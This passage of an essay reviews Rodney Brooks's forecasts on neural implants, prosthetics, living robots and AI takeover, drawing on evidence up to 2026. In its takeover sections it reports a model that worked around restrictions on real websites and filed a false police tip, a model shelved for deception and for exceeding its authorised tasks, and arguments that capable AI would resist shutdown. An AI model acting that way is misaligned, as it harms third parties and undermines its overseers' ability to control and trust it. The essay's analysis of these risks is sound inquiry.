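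PRIMA received its European CE mark in July 2026, which allows sales in 30 countries (Stan, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, 2026). Its maker planned dozens of operations in 2026 and about 200 in 2027, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (*脑机接口迎重大突破*, 2026). More than five million people have the form of macular degeneration it treats. Brooks had mentioned human trials of retinal chips for macular degeneration in 2000, so about 26 years passed between those early trials and a product on sale for this form of the disease.

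Prosthetic legs have improved without being implanted in the body. In the 2000 essay, Brooks describes a researcher from his laboratory, a double amputee who was "all human" from the knees up and prototype robot from the knees down. This was presumably Hugh Herr, who still builds prosthetic legs at MIT. In 2024 Herr's group published a comparison of 14 people with below-knee amputations. For seven of them, surgeons had reconnected pairs of muscles in the remaining part of the leg so that the muscles pulled against each other as in an intact leg. Electrodes on the skin picked up muscle signals, which controlled a powered ankle. The seven who had the surgery reached a top walking speed 41% higher than that of the other seven, and about equal to that of people with two intact legs. This is impressive restoration, but the motor and battery stay outside the body and the user can take the leg off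 at night.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain to control a device, and some also send signals back. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, reviewed the book in *Now monkeys control robots* (Times Higher Education, 2002) and thought Brooks had missed the best work on these interfaces. He complained that Brooks became a "mere reporter" when he turned from his own robots to implants. Brooks described how Miguel Nicolelis had used signals from owl monkeys' brains to direct a robot arm at MIT over the Internet. But he barely mentioned that Philip Kennedy, at Emory University, had already let human patients operate a computer mouse with their brain signals, and he didn't name Kennedy. Brooks also wrote that the monkeys would one day feel the forces on the robot arm, while Warwick said that such research was already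 under way with people.

Warwick's complaint about the omission seems fair. A person first controlled a cursor through a brain implant in 1998, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *100 people globally use brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials* (2025). But the omission barely weakens the forecast. Human trials were better evidence than monkey experiments that implants could restore lost abilities, so including them would have helped Brooks's case. He also could not have learned from Kennedy's work in 2002 how slowly the field would move. Only about 100 people were using such interfaces in trials 27 years after that first cursor, as the article's title indicates. The total has grown since, but it is probably still in the low hundreds at most.

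China's national regulator gave the first approval for sale on 13 March 2026 to NEO, which the Shanghai company Neuracle developed with Tsinghua University to restore partial hand movement after injuries to the spinal cord in the neck, as Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* reports. The evidence came from 32 patients, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) called NEO the first invasive device of its kind to reach the market, and said Neuracle expected to treat its first patient outside the trials that year. Paradromics, an American competitor, points out in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* that NEO is epidural: it rests on the membrane around the brain and does not enter the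 brain. Paradromics has an interest in drawing this distinction, but it matters because electrodes outside the membrane are safer and generally pick up less detail.

No comparable implant is on sale in the United States. By November 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people. That month, the Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible. Paradromics is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, it announced the first implantation in its feasibility study.

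The most impressive result so far concerns speech. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to talk, a computer translates the signals into words. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, wanted to know whether such a system would work in a patient's home as well as in a laboratory, and it did. Over two years Harrell used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. The 99% figure comes from controlled tests. Harrell also works full time.

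One man's experience may not be typical, and it is hard to compare with other trials. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues reviewed the research in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* and found no standard set of clinically meaningful outcomes. A trial can report words per minute, cursor speed or grip, none of which directly measures how much easier a patient's life becomes. Still, two years of daily use is strong evidence that restoring speech can work outside the laboratory.

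### Healthy people

Brooks's reasoning about restoration has held up well, although the devices have been slow to arrive. Almost nobody has gone on to use implants for enhancement. The Pew Research Center noted that companies and researchers were developing neural devices only for people with a medical need, and every approved device and trial described above is also for such people.

Warwick and Kennedy themselves are two of the rare exceptions. In March 2002 surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in Warwick's healthy left arm. Over about three months he used it to control a robotic hand and to sense distances through an ultrasonic detector, which is enhancement in Brooks's sense. In 2014 Kennedy travelled to Belize and paid a surgeon to put electrodes into his own healthy brain, because he wanted to record the signals behind speech. He temporarily lost the ability to speak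 and later had to have the electrodes removed.

A few thousand people, many of them in Sweden, have also had tiny chips put under the skin of a hand to open doors or identify themselves. These chips count as machine parts in healthy bodies, but they don't connect to the nervous system, and a key card does much the same job.

Surveys show some demand for more. In a 2024 YouGov survey covering 17 countries and territories, 20% of respondents said they would consider a brain chip, though this doesn't show that they would have the operation if a product existed. In a 2016 Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans said they would not want an implant that greatly improved their concentration and ability to process information. The later Pew survey, of 10,260 American adults, found much more support for medical uses, with 77% in favour of brain implants for purposes such as helping paralysed people move,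 according to Gizmodo. About 60% said they would be comfortable with an enhancement chip if they could turn its effects on and off, and 53% if it required no surgery.

Those answers suggest that surgery is a large part of the problem. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept a chance of infection or bleeding in the brain to communicate at 56 words a minute, but a healthy person already speaks at around 150 and can dictate to a phone.

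Getting information into the brain is harder still. Cochlear implants work with a few dozen electrodes because the auditory nerve leads to a brain that already interprets sound. Nobody knows where to put electrodes to deliver the meaning of a text message. The implant that Brooks imagined for his grandchildren could probably convey the message as speech through the auditory nerve, but an earphone can already convey it as speech.

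An implant also has to last. In 2024, many of the fine threads in Neuralink's first participant slipped out of place within weeks, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance. Upgrading an implant's hardware usually requires another operation, whereas people can replace a phone every few years. Users also depend on the maker staying in business, as Argus II users discovered. PRIMA's previous owner, the French company Pixium Vision, became insolvent while researchers were still following the trial's patients, and the device survived because Science Corporation bought it.

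Phones have brought about much of what Brooks expected from the Internet implant. Teenagers message their friends while their parents think they are listening. The College Board, which runs the SAT, does have to keep pupils off the Internet during the test, so it bans phones and smartwatches. In many places, life without a smartphone is so difficult that owning one is close to compulsory. Brooks was right that people would want constant connection and feel pressure to keep up, but he was wrong to assume that the connection would have to go inside the body.

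This may change if implants become much safer or offer something no external device can match. That seems very unlikely by 2032, when the first American pivotal trial may only recently have led to a product for paralysed people. The grandchildren's implant has longer to arrive, but it will have to compete with the phones and glasses of that time.

### Robots made of living material

Brooks also expected robots to become more biological. His colleague Tom Knight had engineered *E. coli* bacteria to perform very simple computations and produce different proteins as a result. Brooks hoped that engineers would eventually have digital control over what happens inside cells, so that large groups of them could do useful work. He suggested that in 30 years people might grow a table instead of growing a tree, cutting it down and making the table from its wood. He offered this as a theoretical example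 and said it was a long way off.

Engineers have since taken small steps towards growing a table. In the early 2020s, Ashley Beckwith, Luis Fernando Velásquez-García and colleagues at MIT grew small samples of wood-like material from the cells of a flowering plant, in shapes chosen in advance. The method is not used to make household furniture.

Robots with living parts exist too, but mostly in laboratories. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Waseda University presented an 18-centimetre robotic hand whose fingers bend when lab-grown human muscle contracts. The hand could make a scissors gesture, but it had to float in liquid, and its muscle tired after about ten minutes and needed an hour's rest. Ordinary motors are far better for almost any job, which probably explains why the household and warehouse robots of 2026 contain no living tissue.

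Living material may turn out to be more useful in implants. Stan reports that Science Corporation is working on a brain interface that uses lab-grown neurons to connect electronics to the brain. Developers of such designs hope that living cells can form connections with the brain's neurons that metal electrodes cannot. If the interface works, a patient would carry a partly living device, which is closer to what Brooks meant by a merger than anything now on sale.

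## Why Brooks ruled out a robot takeover, and whether the argument holds

Brooks thought the merger would also remove the danger from robots. Reporters kept asking him whether very smart robots would decide that people were useless and take over. In his 2000 essay for Edge, he answered that this would never happen because there would be no unmodified people left to take over from. In 2002 he gave Salon two further reasons that don't depend on the merger: builders would notice and control traits they disliked, and no lone genius could build a dangerous robot.

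### The takeovers he was answering

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had gone furthest. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he looked forward to it. Charles Rubin quotes the passage in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature", a 2003 essay in *The New Atlantis* that argues against such forecasts. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body and that "the rest is jelly", so people could survive by moving the pattern into a machine. According to Kurzweil, Brooks recalls in *Flesh and Machines* that when he first met Moravec, Moravec was living in his Stanford laboratory and musing about tree-like robots.

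Kurzweil also forecast a merger, but he expected it to end with people becoming software. Brooks was doubtful, and told Salon that a person's consciousness might be so tied to one brain that nobody would manage to transfer it to software for three or four hundred years.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took these forecasts as a warning. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 article for Wired, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves. He also feared that small groups could misuse these technologies, because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

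Kevin Warwick had predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines more intelligent than people would take control within decades. He then decided to join them and began putting electronics into his own body. He opened his October 2002 review of Brooks's book in Times Higher Education by declaring that robots were out and cyborgs were in. Both men saw merging with machines as a way to avoid a takeover, but Warwick thought people had to choose it to escape a real danger, while Brooks thought it would happen anyway.

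### People a step ahead of the robots

In the Edge essay, Brooks makes two claims that don't fit together well. He says the line between people and robots will disappear, so nobody will be left for the robots to displace. But he also says "robot-people" will stay a step ahead of "pure robots", which assumes that the line is still there. He gives a slightly different version on page 236 of the book, in a passage reproduced in a Stanford document titled *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. There he writes that people will redesign their bodies and genomes until they can match any robot, and that "we will be taking over from ourselves".

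Brooks argued in his IEEE Spectrum essay *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) that people would always be ahead of the machines because they would put the technologies used to build the machines into their own heads and bodies. An abridged text of the essay appears in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008).

This works for some technologies, since a better motor for a robot's ankle is also a better motor for a prosthetic ankle. But it works badly for the technology that has made machines more intelligent. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks notes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of adjustable weights and need more than a terabyte of storage. He considers them too big to run on a phone, so they are certainly too big to run on an implant in the skull. An implant could connect its owner to a data centre by radio, but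 the computation would still happen in the data centre, which anyone with a phone can already use.

The two technologies have also moved at very different speeds. In the 2008 essay, Brooks listed four abilities that any true artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's, would need:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
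- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks thought building a machine with all four abilities might take ten years or a hundred. Eighteen years later, software recognises everyday objects and uses language far better than a four-year-old does. Robots' hands are still much less capable than a six-year-old's, and social understanding is harder to judge. Over the same period, perhaps a few hundred people received implanted brain–computer interfaces, nearly all of them to try to regain a lost ability. Capable AI arrived before capable robots, whereas Brooks had expected enhanced people to compete with machines that had bodies.

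Brooks could reply that enhancement doesn't require surgery. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, made this point in the same issue of Spectrum. One of his routes to superhuman intelligence was a person working closely with a computer, and he thought that a well-trained person with the right equipment could already "look very smart indeed". On this view, people stay ahead because a person with an AI system can do more than the system alone. That is true as long as the person contributes something, but chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone, but programs then became so strong that a human partner added very little.

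Brooks's argument also requires enhancement to reach most people, yet he expected the first decades of the century to be a "moral battleground" in which some people would reject the technology. Robots could still displace anyone who refused it or couldn't afford it. Rubin asks whether the "we" in such forecasts includes a Chinese peasant.

Finally, the argument holds only if enhanced people still want roughly what everyone else wants. Brooks writes "we" without distinguishing between the two groups. Warwick said bluntly that people who refused to improve themselves would become the chimpanzees of the future. If he was right, the robot-people might keep the pure robots in check and still take over from everyone else. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument, because faster implants would make it worse.

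### Robots built one after another

Brooks's second argument is better. He told Salon that nobody would build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. Over 20 to 40 years, people would build one robot after another and decide what they liked and disliked. If they didn't like "uppity robots", they would "put controls in them".

For this to work, a dangerous trait has to show up while it is still harmless, the builders have to notice it, and the controls have to be effective. The builders must also be willing to give up a product they could otherwise sell.

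OpenAI showed that willingness in 2026. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The reported problems included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. This is close to what Brooks described, and it happened despite the industry's strong commercial reasons to release the model.

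Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune and The Business Times described one case from July, in which a version of Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The incident took two months to come to light, a delay the police called unacceptable.

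Anthropic responded as Brooks would have expected. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and judged that the actions had done minimal harm. But the restrictions were also controls, and they failed, and the company found out afterwards. Noticing and correcting mistakes works well when they are small, like the false tip that the police site marked as spam. Brooks gave no reason why every mistake should be small, apart from his belief that progress would be gradual.

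He defended that belief in 2008, when he wrote that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. He thinks that once AI can do good scientific work, it can increasingly automate the work of improving AI, and progress could then become too fast for people to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out this reasoning in a 2015 reply to Brooks, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

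In the 2008 essay, Brooks also wondered whether some kind of AGI might already exist on Google's servers without anyone knowing. At a conference in 2007, he had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had seen any unexpected properties emerge in its network, and Norvig said it hadn't. Brooks may have meant the suggestion playfully, but if an intelligence could arise unnoticed, people could not be sure of catching its bad traits early.

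The argument is also hard to reconcile with his premise that people are machines, which implies that engineers could build other machines that want things. When Salon asked whether such robots might want to survive and reproduce, Brooks saw no reason why not. A machine that wants to survive has a reason to resist being switched off. And if it deserved rights, as Brooks thought some robots eventually might, putting controls in it would be morally troubling as well as difficult. Builders could avoid the problem by leaving such desires out, but Brooks would then need to show that they know how.

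### A 747 in the backyard

Salon also asked about a fiendish genius who builds a Frankenstein robot. Brooks compared this to somebody building a 747 in his backyard and said he didn't see it happening.

Brooks was right about the cost of building such a machine. His 2026 scorecard puts the cost of training a new version of a large language model in the billions of dollars, with data centres full of the most expensive chips available, which is beyond any amateur. However, a lone person doesn't have to build the machine. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, observes that software costs nothing to copy, and this is where his comparison with an aircraft fails. Someone who steals the plans of a 747 still needs a factory, but someone who obtains the weights of a trained model has the model itself. Several companies publish their weights for anyone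 to download and modify. Joy's worry about knowledge alone therefore fits this case much better than Brooks's aircraft comparison does.

Brooks argues in the same post that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991, and Microsoft accepted it only in 2012. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow economic effects, but it is much less reassuring about misuse or loss of control, since one copy in the wrong place may be enough to cause either.

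Brooks's argument covers only lone inventors. Large companies can build machines that a lone inventor can't, as Boeing did with more than 1,500 747s. If a large company or a government can build a dangerous machine, safety depends on whether it notices the danger and acts on it.

### Merging as replacement

A complete merger might itself be the end of humanity. Brooks nearly says so when he writes that people will be taking over from themselves. Quional, in *Book Review*, gives the book's closing message as "The distinction between us and robots is going to disappear", and reads it as a new view of humanity that still centres on emotion and empathy. Joy was much less comfortable with the idea, and doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, or even human.

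Rubin develops the objection at length, though he aims it at Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others and never names Brooks. He argues that a person who became a machine would think far faster, forget nothing and have different senses. The closest comparison he can find is between an adult and the baby that adult can't remember being. He adds that a distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life, and that people share more with that ancestor than they would with their machine successors. The successors' world might therefore be worthless by our standards even if it were good by theirs.

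Much of this does not apply to Brooks, because he doubted uploading would be possible and expected people to keep their bodies, however altered. A deaf person who receives a cochlear implant is plainly the same person afterwards. But Rubin also points out that there is no obvious place to stop between replacing a defective part and replacing everything. Moravec had conceded that even his immortals would have to "die bit by bit" as they replaced old parts to keep up with their competitors.

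Gradual change is not always a loss. Every adult has changed gradually from a child, and few people regard growing up as a kind of death. The important questions are probably whether people choose the changes and whether they keep what they care about. Brooks told Salon that people would be "making those decisions along the way". But he also expected competition to make implants nearly compulsory for pupils, which would leave them little choice. If competition drives the merger, people could gradually lose what they value even without a robot takeover.

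### From merging to slow progress

In his 2008 essay, Brooks still relied on merging. He repeated that there would be no "us" to take over from, and added that he strongly suspected truly artificial intelligences would not arrive before 2030. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he no longer used the merger argument. He told readers to relax because malevolent AI was probably centuries away. Such an AI would need to understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have dexterous hands or other tools that could outdo people's own. With spectacular luck, he wrote, researchers might produce an AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

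MIRI had two main replies. The first was that AI can be dangerous without being malevolent. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who explains that a system optimising a goal that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program that plans deliveries to save time and fuel might leave the drivers no time to sleep if its goal doesn't account for sleep. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

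The second reply concerns timing. Brooks cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that everybody was guessing. Yet he was still confident in his own prediction. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the analysis, objected that it didn't justify confidence that AI was either near or far off. MIRI added that a distant date would be little comfort if safe AI took even longer to develop than AI.

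Brooks (2017) did answer the first point in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, where he denied that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal yet fail to understand the problems it was causing people. This is a fair criticism of stories in which a brilliant machine takes its instructions absurdly literally. But a machine could understand what people want and still not act on it, just as con artists understand their victims very well and cheat them anyway.

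Brooks also dismissed attempts to prove mathematically that AI shares human goals. People had lived with horses for thousands of years, he wrote, and had "not a single theorem about horses". He is probably right that nobody will soon prove much about the goals of a large AI system. The comparison with horses is less convincing, because horses are stronger than people but can't write programs or copy themselves.

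MIRI's point about dates looks much stronger now than it did in 2015. In the 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. Brooks has since acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, although he calls the field narrow. His more recent forecast about employment has held up better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that coding was not about to disappear as a job, though the tasks might shift. Anthropic's engineers now increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

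Brooks's 2026 view of language models is closer to his second argument from 2002. He writes in the scorecard that they produce what sounds like an answer but may or may not be accurate. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using Apple software functions that didn't exist. He therefore thinks developers must surround the models with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", and expects much of the competition over the next decade to be about these mechanisms. He worries mainly about false answers that sound confident. The Anthropic incidents involved models that took actions, but the remedy is similar.

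Brooks still thinks machines with minds of their own are a long way off. He predicts that an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse will come no earlier than 2030, and a robot with any real idea of its own existence no earlier than 2050. The kind of danger Russell describes does not seem to require either.

By November 2026, Brooks sounded less certain about the limits of current methods. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he credits machine learning with "tremendous success after success" but compares it to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for almost two centuries before it stopped producing major innovations around 1900. He writes that current methods may run out in the same way, but nobody knows when, or how far they can go first. This position is more modest than telling everyone to relax, and easier to defend, but it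 gives little reassurance about a takeover because a technology can do a great deal before it runs out, as steam did.

Other researchers disagree just as sharply. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer whom Brooks had cited approvingly in 2014, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and described the young people who resign over it as naive and eager for attention. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect what the machines will be able to do.

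### Merging as a defence against AI

While Brooks stopped relying on the merger, two people who run AI companies took it up. Elon Musk said when he presented Neuralink's technology in 2019 that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them choose to merge with it. A year later he summed up the company's mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that merging was probably the best outcome people could hope for, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that announced its plans in January 2026.

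Musk and Altman think somebody has to build the merger because they worry about AI, whereas Brooks thought nobody had to worry about a takeover because the merger would happen by itself. But their plan needs the same things to go right as his forecast did, and they are also helping to develop the AI that enhanced people would have to keep up with.

A faster connection doesn't settle who is in control, either. If an AI system's goals conflict with its user's, a direct link to the brain gives it more influence over that user. If its goals are compatible, people are already fairly safe without an implant, though one might still help them keep up at work. In his post, Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, but his examples were of technology controlling people. He cited phones that tell people what to do, social media feeds that determine how they feel and search engines that decide what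 they think.
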